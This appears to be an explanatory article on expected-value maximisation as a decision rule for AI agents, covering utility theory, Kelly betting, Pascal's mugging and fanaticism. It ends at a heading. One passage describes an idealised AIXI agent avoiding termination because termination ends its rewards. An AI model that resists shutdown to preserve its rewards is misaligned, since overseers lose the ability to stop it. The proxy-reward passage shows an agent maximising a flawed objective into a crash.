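# Expected-value maximisation as a decision rule for AI agents, and how it can fail

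## What it means to maximise expected value

Expected-value maximisation is a rule for choosing between actions whose results are uncertain. For each action, an agent that follows the rule scores every possible outcome, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Mathematicians first developed the rule for games of chance. Economists and philosophers later made a version of it the standard account of rational choice, and computer scientists now use it to define the task of many AI agents. Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether a highly capable agent that followed the rule would serve people well or cause a catastrophe, and much of their disagreement is about which part of the calculation they expect to go wrong.

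The expected value of an action a is

EV(a) = Σ p(o | a) × v(o)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome o, p(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and v(o) is the payoff, counted in some quantity such as money or lives. Suppose an agent can have $40 for certain, or can toss a fair coin for $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The sure option is worth $40. The coin toss is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50, so an agent that maximises expected money tosses the coin. Losses enter the sum with a minus sign. In an example from Effective Altruism Concepts' *acts states and outcomes*, a buyer who hopes to resell a painting has a 60% chance of gaining $20 and a 40% chance of losing $50. The purchase has an expected value of −$8, and the buyer does better to leave the painting alone.

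### Expected utility and attitudes to risk

Plenty of people would take the $40 all the same, and they need not be making a mistake. To someone who needs $40 for a train home tonight, the first $40 matters a good deal more than the next $60. Expected utility theory allows for this by replacing the payoff with a utility function u, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it:

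EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, traces this step to Daniel Bernoulli, who used it in 1738 to explain why nobody would pay much for a coin-tossing game whose average payoff is infinite. Utility may rise with money without rising in proportion to it, and the shape of the function determines how the agent treats risk. Here are four agents facing the same choice, each with a different utility for x dollars:

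| Utility of x dollars | Sure $40 | Coin toss | Choice | Sure sum exactly as good as the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 40 | 50 | coin toss | $50 |
| √x | 6.32 | 5 | sure $40 | $25 |
| x² | 1,600 | 5,000 | coin toss | $70.71 |
| x/(x + 50) | 0.44 | 0.33 | sure $40 | $25 |

An agent whose utility is x values a gamble at its average payoff, and economists call it risk-neutral. The square root is a concave function, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. An agent with that utility function is risk-averse and values the toss at only $25. Squaring x instead makes the agent risk-seeking. All four agents maximise expected utility. The rule alone does not determine an agent's attitude to risk, so anyone who objects that maximisers are reckless gamblers needs to specify what utility function they have in mind.

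The agents with utilities √x and x/(x + 50) behave alike here but choose differently when the prizes grow. The square root is an unbounded utility function because it keeps growing past any limit as the prize increases. An agent with that utility will give up the sure $40 for a 1% chance of any prize above $400,000, and however small the chance becomes, it will still accept the gamble if the prize is large enough. The function x/(x + 50) is bounded because it stays below 1 for every prize. A 1% chance of winning therefore adds less than 0.01 to that agent's expected utility, so it keeps the sure $40, which has a utility of 0.44. A risk-averse agent can still accept gambles it is very unlikely to win if its utility is unbounded.

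### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

We have not yet explained why an agent should average its utilities rather than, for instance, look only at the worst case. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered this in 1944 by starting from the agent's preferences and working out when a utility function must fit them. The preferences are over lotteries, which are options with a known probability for each outcome, and four axioms constrain them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how lotteries can measure utility with the example of a traveller who ranks three holiday destinations, Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last. Some of the illustrations below use the same traveller.

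- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one as good as the other. An agent breaks this axiom if it can make no comparison between teaching two more people to read and enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty.
- Transitivity: if Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as good as Amsterdam, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a one-in-ten chance of tea to a one-in-ten chance of coffee, if the other nine chances bring the same thing either way.
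- Continuity: some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok. No outcome is so bad that the agent refuses every risk of it, much as people will cross a street for a $10 note despite a minute chance of death.

Under the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. In the traveller's case, the proof constructs this function by giving Amsterdam, the worst outcome, a utility of 0 and Cardiff, the best, a utility of 1. If the traveller finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The same method gives a utility to every other outcome between the worst and the best. By independence, each prize in a complicated lottery can then be replaced with its equivalent chance of the best outcome. This reduces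 every lottery to a single probability of getting the best outcome rather than the worst, and that probability is the lottery's expected utility.

The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary. If Amsterdam scored 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would score 4, and the traveller would make the same choices. Utility in this sense summarises which gambles an agent would accept. It doesn't measure how much pleasure the agent would feel, or show whether one agent gains more than another from the same trip.

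Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. The economist Maurice Allais published the classic case in 1953. Many people choose $2,400 for certain over a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people choose a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400, where either gamble otherwise gives nothing. No utility function fits both choices, because the first implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second implies the reverse. The theorem therefore rules out the Allais pattern, although it allows risk aversion that comes from a concave utility function. Whether a rational or capable agent has to satisfy the axioms is disputed.

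Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, which is more reasonable for casino games than for most decisions. Leonard Savage removed that limitation in 1954. His agent ranks acts whose results depend on the state of the world, such as going for a walk without an umbrella when it may rain. If the ranking satisfies a longer list of axioms, it determines both a utility function and a unique set of subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief. For example, someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely. The axioms require beliefs to be consistent with one another but not accurate, so an agent can maximise expected utility faultlessly with probabilities that are badly wrong.

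### Acting as if, and actually calculating

These theorems concern patterns of preference and don't specify what goes on inside the agent. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* treats expected utility as a standard for assessing decisions, so rational agents act as if they maximised it but may not even have the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* adds that the probabilities and utilities derived from an agent's preferences need not match its actual beliefs and desires, although a match may be the best explanation of why the preferences fit the pattern. Theorists have long disagreed about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) contrasts realists, who take utility to be something real, such as strength of desire, with formalists, who take it to be only a convenient way to represent preferences.

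An explicit maximiser, by contrast, represents its options, computes the expected value of each and picks the option with the highest. This difference matters for AI because a system that searches for the highest-scoring option may find actions that nobody foresaw, while a system whose habits happen to fit a utility function in familiar situations may not search this way.

### Where AI and ethics use the rule

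AI engineers rarely write down a utility function under that name. Naudé lists value functions, reward functions and loss functions among its counterparts, a loss being a quantity that the system minimises. The closest match comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The agent's policy, a rule that specifies what to do in each situation, produces a stream of rewards r. Adding them up gives the return:

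G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the search for the policy with the highest expected return as a case of maximising expected utility. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent does slightly better by getting it sooner. If rewards have an upper limit, discounting also limits utility. For example, if no single reward exceeds 1, the return at γ = 0.99 cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

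Reinforcement learning also illustrates the difference between calculating expected value and acting as if one had. In Q-learning, the agent estimates the expected return of each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly during training to raise expected return. The finished policy can then choose an action without comparing any expectations. The maximising happens in training, and Murphy notes that for many common kinds of policy these methods provably reach only a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve. Expected return is the target of training, but how closely the trained system resembles a maximiser of anything is an empirical question.

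AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is at the opposite extreme from a trained network. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights as it observes the world, and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could carry out this calculation, but AIXI is useful in theory as a precise model of a general-purpose maximiser. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend the design from rewards to a wide class of other utility functions. They also give an example of how such an agent would treat its own termination. One action gives a reward of 1 per step, and another gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending everything, with no reward for that step or afterwards. If the reward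 at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ, always taking the safe action has an expected value of 1 and always taking the dangerous one has an expected value of 2/3. The agent therefore chooses the safe action because termination would end its rewards, without needing any fear of death.

In ethics, the payoffs are moral. Effective Altruism Concepts gives the number of lives improved as an example of what an ideal moral decision-maker might weigh. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, commonly maximise expected total welfare under uncertainty. If the coin toss is for lives instead of dollars, their rule favours an even chance of saving a hundred people over saving forty for certain. The usual reason for caution, that a hundredth dollar may matter less than the first, is weaker here because a hundredth life seems to matter as much as the first. This version of the rule therefore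 tends to be risk-neutral about lives.

An agent can maximise expected utility without being a utilitarian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the description of an outcome can include the fact that the agent lied to bring it about, and the agent can assign low utility to such outcomes. Absolute prohibitions are harder to accommodate. If avoiding killing an innocent person takes priority over everything else, the agent has to account for the fact that very many ordinary acts carry some tiny chance of killing one.

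### The designer's objective and the agent's

An AI agent gets its utility function from someone else, and the transfer is imperfect. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy formalise this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). A true reward function represents the designer's preferences over outcomes. Those preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent receives a proxy reward function, which engineers might code by hand or fit to human judgements. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, but the designer judges the result by the true reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) compares this to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party acts on behalf of another whose goals differ from its own.

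*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a railway example to show how little the two objectives need to differ. Two trains are approaching a junction where an agent controls two switches.

| Setting of the switches | True objective | Proxy objective |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

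The proxy is right about three of the four settings, but the agent still crashes the trains because maximising the proxy leads it to choose the one setting that the proxy gets wrong. It scores 0 on the true objective, while an agent that set the switches at random would average 0.5. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises it, covers cases like this. Checking every setting soon becomes impractical as the number of switches grows, since twenty switches have more than a million settings.

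A maximiser can choose badly because of its utility function, its probability estimates or the rule that combines them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides expected utility theory into three corresponding components. At the junction, the fault is in the utility function. If an agent with the true objective wrecked the same trains because it misjudged which way a switch was set, the fault would be in its estimates. The fault is harder to locate when the values and the estimates both look right. Suppose an agent with the true objective can either turn train 2, which is worth 0.7, or send both trains straight on over a faulty switch with a 20% chance of a crash. Going straight on is worth 0.9 without a crash and 0 with one, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the agent accepts a one-in-five risk of a crash to spare one train a detour. A railway manager might conclude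 that maximising is the wrong rule. A defender of the rule would say that the utilities are wrong. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction, the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0 represent which risks of a crash the humans would accept, so if they refuse this one, the detour should have scored more than 0.72.

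## Repeated bets with a high average and near-certain ruin

Suppose a gambler can bet at even odds on a coin that comes up in their favour 51% of the time, and puts everything they own on every toss. A win doubles their wealth and a loss wipes it out. Each round multiplies expected wealth by 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02, so ten rounds multiply it by 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22. But the gambler must win all ten tosses to have anything left, and the chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%. The expected wealth comes entirely from those rare cases, in which the gambler ends up with 1,024 times the original stake. After a hundred rounds, expected wealth is 7.2 times the original stake, and the chance of having anything left is about 6 in 10³⁰.

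A risk-neutral maximiser accepts every round. An agent with wealth w keeps w if it stops and has an expected 1.02w if it tosses again, whatever w is. Planning ahead does not change this. The agent knows it will bet in the tenth round if it gets that far, so each dollar it brings to that round has an expected value of $1.02. It therefore bets in the ninth round too, and so on back to the first. A plan to stop after five rounds has an expected value of 1.10 times the stake, which is less than the expected value of continuing.

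If the game has no last round, the agent has no best plan. Stopping one round later always has a higher expected value, but an agent that never stops goes broke with probability one. John Kelly analysed this kind of bet in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) and remarked that the high expected value would be "little comfort" to the gambler.

### The world as the stake

The economist Tyler Cowen put a version of the bet to Sam Bankman-Fried in an interview (*Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, Conversations with Tyler, January 2022). Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian, and said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare.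 Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would play it, and keep playing, double or nothing.

Bankman-Fried first said that copying the Earth might not double the value if the two Earths could interact, because people from the first might have settled the second anyway. He also asked how anyone could know that the game worked as described. He then took the game as a "pure hypothetical" and did not object when Cowen inferred that he would keep playing. Cowen asked whether this would lead to nonexistence, as in the St. Petersburg paradox, the coin-tossing puzzle that Bernoulli tried to solve. Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence" instead. The chance of that outcome over ten rounds is 0.12%.

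FTX failed in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for defrauding its customers (Confino, 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). The judge described him as willing to toss a coin for life on Earth, and Cowen (2024, *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*) set that remark beside the passage from the interview. The collapse doesn't prove the decision rule wrong, because Bankman-Fried's crime was fraud, which people can commit or refuse to commit whatever their attitude to risk, and a single loss can't show whether a bet was a good one. The fraud doesn't clear the rule either, since nobody knows how an honest risk-neutral owner would have run the company.

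About two months before FTX failed, Holden Karnofsky, who funded effective altruist organisations, published a different warning in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022). He wrote that anyone who maximises X is "asking for trouble by default", because they put everything else aside for X and may damage things whose importance they haven't noticed. He thought effective altruists were especially exposed because they can't define or measure the good they want to maximise. For example, they disagree about whether a future with more people in it is better or worse. Some might also decide that utilitarianism allows them to break promises or mislead donors. Karnofsky thought that if even a fifth of the movement's utilitarians did so, it would be an unusually dishonest community.

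One reply is that a competent maximiser would see that honesty leads to better outcomes. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could argue this convincingly enough to restrain everybody, and he credited effective altruists' good conduct mostly to their moderation. A commenter objected that the stronger social pressure on effective altruists was already towards moderation, so they also needed reminding why maximising matters. Karnofsky noted that his concern resembled the worry in AI alignment that a powerful system might maximise something not quite right. But his warning is about the objective, and would apply even to an agent that never gambled. In Cowen's game, the payoffs are assumed to be correct, and repeated betting still makes ruin almost certain.

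### Betting a fraction of wealth

Kelly's gambler stakes only a fraction f of current wealth on each toss. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so W wins and L losses turn an initial V₀ into V₀(1 + f)ᵂ(1 − f)ᴸ. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. If the chance of winning is p, the expected increase in log wealth per round is

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

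The derivative is zero at the maximum, so p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1. A gambler with a 51% chance of winning therefore stakes 2% of wealth each time, and would stake everything only if certain to win.

The table below shows wealth after 1,000 rounds at several stakes, as a multiple of starting wealth. The median gambler wins 510 tosses and loses 490.

| Stake per round | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
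|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 2% | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| 4% | 2.22 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 7.37 | 0.05 |
| 100% | about 400 million | 0 |

Average final wealth keeps rising as the stake grows, but median wealth is highest at a stake of 2%. At stakes above about 4%, the typical gambler loses money even though the coin favours them.

Over many rounds, the share of wins settles near 51% and the growth rate of wealth near g(f). Kelly showed that, as a result, a gambler who stakes 2p − 1 will with probability one eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. This can take a long time when the edge is small. At 51%, the Kelly gambler has about a 60% chance of being slightly behind after ten rounds, and nearly a 40% chance of being behind after a thousand. Kelly also conceded that if play ends after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how much the gambler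 values having a fortune compared with being broke.

The rule maximises expected log wealth, but Kelly denied that it had anything to do with how much the gambler values money. He used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets when the gambler reinvests his winnings. In Kelly's contrasting example, a man's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His wins and losses add up instead of multiplying, so he does best in the long run by maximising expected money on every bet.

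### Samuelson's lunch bet

*A resource theory of gambling* (2025) describes the economist Paul Samuelson as one of the most prominent critics of Kelly's proposal. His best-known argument about repetition is in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), where he recalls offering some lunch colleagues a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. His answer sounds sensible, because a hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall.

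Samuelson proved that someone who maximises expected utility, and who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could bring them to, should also refuse the series. Whatever happens in the first ninety-nine tosses, this person would rather not take the last one, so a hundred tosses are worse than ninety-nine. By the same reasoning, ninety-nine are worse than ninety-eight, and so on down to no tosses at all, which is the best option. The colleague had focused on the small chance of losing and neglected the size of the possible loss, which had grown from $100 for one toss to $10,000 for a hundred.

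The condition about wealth matters because some people would refuse the single bet when poor and accept it when richer. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series may be worth taking for them, as long as losses at low wealth don't carry an infinite penalty. This doesn't apply to an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth. It accepts the single bet once it has more than $200, but it refuses any series that could leave it with nothing, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

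His argument also works in reverse. A risk-neutral agent gains expected utility from every all-in toss at 51%, whatever its wealth, so it has to approve of the whole series. The law of large numbers makes the bets average out only if losses leave the gambler able to continue. Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked to split the risk into a hundred bets of $2 against $1, where the most he could lose is $100. Insurance companies similarly reduce risk by dividing it among more owners. Kelly's gambler also keeps each stake small. The player in Cowen's game cannot divide or reduce the stake, because the whole Earth is at risk in every round.

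### Averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters argues that the mistake is taking expectations at all. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, describe a bet on a fair coin in which heads raises wealth by 50% and tails cuts it by 40%. Expected wealth grows by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a gambler loses about 5% per toss in the long run. Collins (2024), in *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics*, simulated 10,000 people who each started with $100 and took this bet 100 times. They finished with an average of $22,303 and a median of 52 cents, and 86% lost money.

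Peters and Adamou call a quantity ergodic if its expected value equals its average over time. Wealth in this game is not ergodic. They argue that expected wealth is irrelevant to the gambler's choice, because a gambler lives through only one sequence of tosses and can't share in the winnings from other possible sequences. Instead, they argue, agents should maximise the long-run growth of their wealth. This means acting as if utility were logarithmic when gains and losses multiply, and linear when they add up, as they do for Kelly's man with his weekly dollar. Peters and Adamou conclude that in general "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility".

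Economists have replied that this misunderstands the theory. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) points out that expected utility ranks probability distributions, including those of one-time choices, and that the ranking makes sense even if nobody receives the average. The paper gives a counterexample that starts with $10,000 and lasts three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round. Process B multiplies it by 10, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance each round of multiplying it by 10⁻²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Peters and Adamou's criterion favours A because it has the higher average growth rate, yet A is certain to leave less than a cent, while B gives a better than 99.9% chance of $10 million. An agent with logarithmic utility would also choose A, because it gives so much weight to outcomes near zero. The criterion is meant for long horizons, over which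 B's disaster would eventually happen, but people also have to make choices over only a few rounds.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares growth maximisation with expected-utility theory for an investor who divides money between a safe asset and a risky one. To maximise growth, the investor puts a share (μ − r)/σ² into the risky asset, where μ − r is its extra expected return and σ its volatility. A standard expected-utility investor divides that share by γ, a measure of their risk aversion. With an extra return of 4% and a volatility of 20%, an investor who maximises growth puts all their money into the risky asset, and one with γ = 2 puts in half. The two theories agree only at γ = 1, which is logarithmic utility. The more cautious investor's wealth grows more slowly, but that isn't clearly a mistake if they mind large losses. A gambler who stakes 1% in the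 51% game also grows richer in the long run, so Peters and Adamou overstate the case against expected utility.

The two camps still disagree about how much of this is new. Ford and Kay, in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), call ergodicity economics traditional growth optimisation with "a new metaphysical justification". Peters and ten co-authors answered in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (2023) that experiments can distinguish their theory from expected utility. Collins describes a 2024 experiment in which the same people made 160 choices in an additive setting and 160 in a multiplicative one. The theory predicts a risk-aversion parameter of 0 in the additive setting and 1 in the multiplicative one, and the researchers' estimates were about 0.1 and 1. Collins calls this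 a strong result despite flaws in the design, such as paying participants according to their share of a group's points. The result supports Peters's account of how people choose, but it doesn't show how an agent ought to choose.

### Linear utility or the rule?

Only an agent with almost perfectly linear utility accepts the all-in bet at 51%. If ruin has a utility of 0, the agent accepts when the utility of wealth 2w is more than 1/0.51, or about 1.96, times the utility of wealth w. This ratio is 2 for linear utility and 1.41 for a utility of √x, and even x^0.97 is curved enough for the agent to refuse. For money, then, the problem comes mostly from the linear utility function, and an agent can refuse this bet while still maximising expected utility.

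A curved utility function doesn't always stop an agent from betting everything. If the chance of winning rises to 75%, the agent with utility √x accepts every all-in round, since 0.75 × √2 is more than 1, and after twenty rounds it has about a 0.3% chance of having anything left. This part of the problem does come from the rule, because averaging lets a growing prize make up for a shrinking chance of winning it, and near-certain ruin carries no penalty beyond its effect on the average. In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025) find that over long horizons the best choices of expected-utility maximisers generally depend on arbitrarily unlikely events. Some of these agents make choices that almost surely disappoint because they hope for extraordinary wealth, and others don't grow rich because they fear ruin. A bounded utility function does stop the all-in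 betting. An agent with the utility x/(x + 50) takes the 51% bet only while it has about a dollar or less, and at any odds short of certainty it stops once it is rich enough.

Linear utility is harder to give up when lives are at stake, but a utilitarian can refuse Cowen's game without violating any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms by maximising the expectation of a curved function of total welfare, such as its square root. The function is almost linear over small changes, so they would still prefer an even chance of saving a hundred people to saving forty for certain. The drawback is that the value of saving a life then depends on how many other people exist and how well their lives are going, even if the rescue doesn't affect them.

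## Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Repetition ruins a gambler who stakes everything on each toss, but a single gamble can also cause trouble for a maximiser if its possible prizes are large enough. The oldest example is Bernoulli's St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and it keeps doubling. The expected prize is

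1/2 × $2 + 1/4 × $4 + 1/8 × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

which grows past any finite sum. An agent that maximises expected money would give everything it owns for one ticket, although three tickets in four pay $4 or less.

An agent that starts with nothing and has the concave utility √x values the ticket at only about $5.83. But if the prizes are raised to $4, $16, $64 and so on, their square roots are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces this observation to Karl Menger (1934). Prizes that grow fast enough produce the same result for any unbounded utility function, but not for a bounded one such as x/(x + 50).

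Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that the ticket has no fair price, not even an infinite one. Their character Lin values money linearly. A version of the game that stops after n tosses is worth exactly $n to her, so the full game is worth more to her than any finite sum. But the game always pays a finite sum, so she would never give up something she values above all finite sums to get a ticket. Nothing she could offer is therefore worth exactly as much as the ticket.

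This can cost her money. Lin holds one ticket, and a stranger offers her $100 plus a ticket for a separate game in exchange for hers. She spends $50 on a ride to meet him. When she arrives, she learns that his coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, which makes his ticket worth $16. Her own unplayed ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same after any other result, since every result is finite. In a variant, Lin pays $50 to avoid learning what her ticket has won, because she foresees that, whatever the result, she would pay $100 to swap it for an unplayed ticket.

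### Pascal's mugging

In 2007, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a problem he named Pascal's mugging. Unlike an honest St. Petersburg game, which nobody has enough money to run, it requires only an enormous promise or threat. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, and the number has far more digits than there are atoms in the known universe. The threat is almost certainly empty, but a maximiser that values every life has to multiply its small probability by this number, and no ordinary degree of disbelief makes the product smaller than the value of five dollars.

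The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story in 2009 with Blaise Pascal as the victim and a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger offers to bring back double the money tomorrow if Pascal hands over his wallet. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer, eventually to 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will deliver, the expected gain is 100 happy days, and he gives up the wallet. The real Pascal had argued that people should believe in God because the reward of heaven is infinite. The mugger's offer is finite, so objections to reasoning about infinite rewards don't apply.

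One reply is that Pascal misjudges the probabilities, because a larger promise should be harder to believe. If his probability falls faster than the promised payoff grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability should fall because very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of vast numbers of others, so anyone should doubt that they are one of them. Yudkowsky objected that a person who strictly applied this penalty to large promises would have to keep doubting that they were in such a position despite overwhelming evidence. Even if the penalty stops muggers, it doesn't help with gambles whose probabilities are not in doubt.

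### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas describe a gamble of that kind. A dying person has a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, with each swap multiplying the possible years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

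| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap multiplies the expected years of life by 9.99, so an agent that maximises this number accepts all 50,000 swaps and almost certainly dies that night. Kosonen points out in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that the agent could have stopped when it had a chance of over 99% of living ten billion years.

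Every swap looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles must have at least one of three unwelcome properties:

- Recklessness: for any sure payoff, however good, and any chance above zero, however small, there is some finite payoff large enough that the small chance of it is better than the sure thing.
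- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in the size of a payoff can make up for a slight decrease in its probability, however strictly one defines "slight".
- Non-transitivity: there are gambles A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof generalises the devil's offers. If a theory is not timid, then from any sure payoff there is a series of gambles, each better than the last, that lowers the probability of winning in slight steps to any level above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff, so the theory is reckless. Philosophers who want to avoid both timidity and recklessness can give up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to, though they accept that their paradox gives some reason to take the option more seriously.

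An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if its utility function has no upper bound and timid if it has one. Some other decision rules have the same problem. For example, the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion multiplies the utility of a prize by an adjusted weight instead of its probability, but the product still grows without limit if utility does.

### The case for recklessness

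A dying person might reasonably stop caring about extra years after the first ten billion, but it is harder to stop caring about extra people. In *Summary*, a short account of the paradox, Francis changes the example so that each new ticket saves ten times as many lives. At some point a timid agent refuses to save ten times as many people because the chance of success would be 0.1% lower.

A timid agent's choices can also depend on distant events it cannot affect. Suppose an agent's utility for x happy lives is x/(x + 5), which is bounded. It can take either a 10% chance of creating a trillion lives or a 0.1% chance of creating a thousand, and it prefers the first. It then learns that a planet in another galaxy will have a thousand happy inhabitants in exactly the cases where the 10% gamble would succeed.

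| | Lives in the 10% case | Lives in the 0.1% case | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion, no distant planet | 1 trillion | 0 | 0.1000 |
| Thousand, no distant planet | 0 | 1,000 | 0.0010 |
| Trillion, with distant planet | 1 trillion + 1,000 | 0 | 0.1000 |
| Thousand, with distant planet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1005 |

The agent now prefers the thousand lives, although its choice doesn't affect the planet. In the 10% case, the planet's thousand already brings the total value so close to the agent's ceiling that a trillion more lives add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory ranks options this way in some case. Avoiding such rankings requires separability, the principle that uncertainty about parts of the universe a choice doesn't affect is irrelevant to that choice.

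Kosonen gives another argument from separability, which adds a principle called stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a higher chance of reaching some level. The principle is that the dominating gamble is better. Suppose Safe creates one happy life for certain and Risky has a 10% chance of creating 11. A distant planet will have no inhabitants if Risky's 10% chance comes off. Otherwise it will have between one and ten, each number with a probability of 9%. The total population is then as follows:

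- With Safe, there is a 10% chance of one life and a 9% chance of each number from two to 11.
- With Risky, there is a 9% chance of each number from one to ten and a 10% chance of 11.

Choosing Risky moves one percentage point of probability from the outcome with one life to the outcome with 11 and changes nothing else, so Risky is better when the planet is included. By separability, it is also better without the planet. The same construction works for a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives, and for any smaller chance, so the two principles together imply recklessness. None of this requires assuming that anyone should maximise expected value, and all the gambles have finitely many outcomes.

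Beckstead and Thomas add that people may have to act recklessly even if they think recklessness is probably wrong. Suppose someone is unsure which theory of value is correct and also uses expected utility to handle this uncertainty. Suppose too that they prefer one option to another whenever some of the theories they take seriously favour it and none oppose it. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that their own utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If even one of those is unbounded, the sum generally is too. But this conclusion may be a reason not to handle moral uncertainty this way. Some philosophers think people should instead follow whichever theory they find most likely.

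### Unbounded utility and dominance

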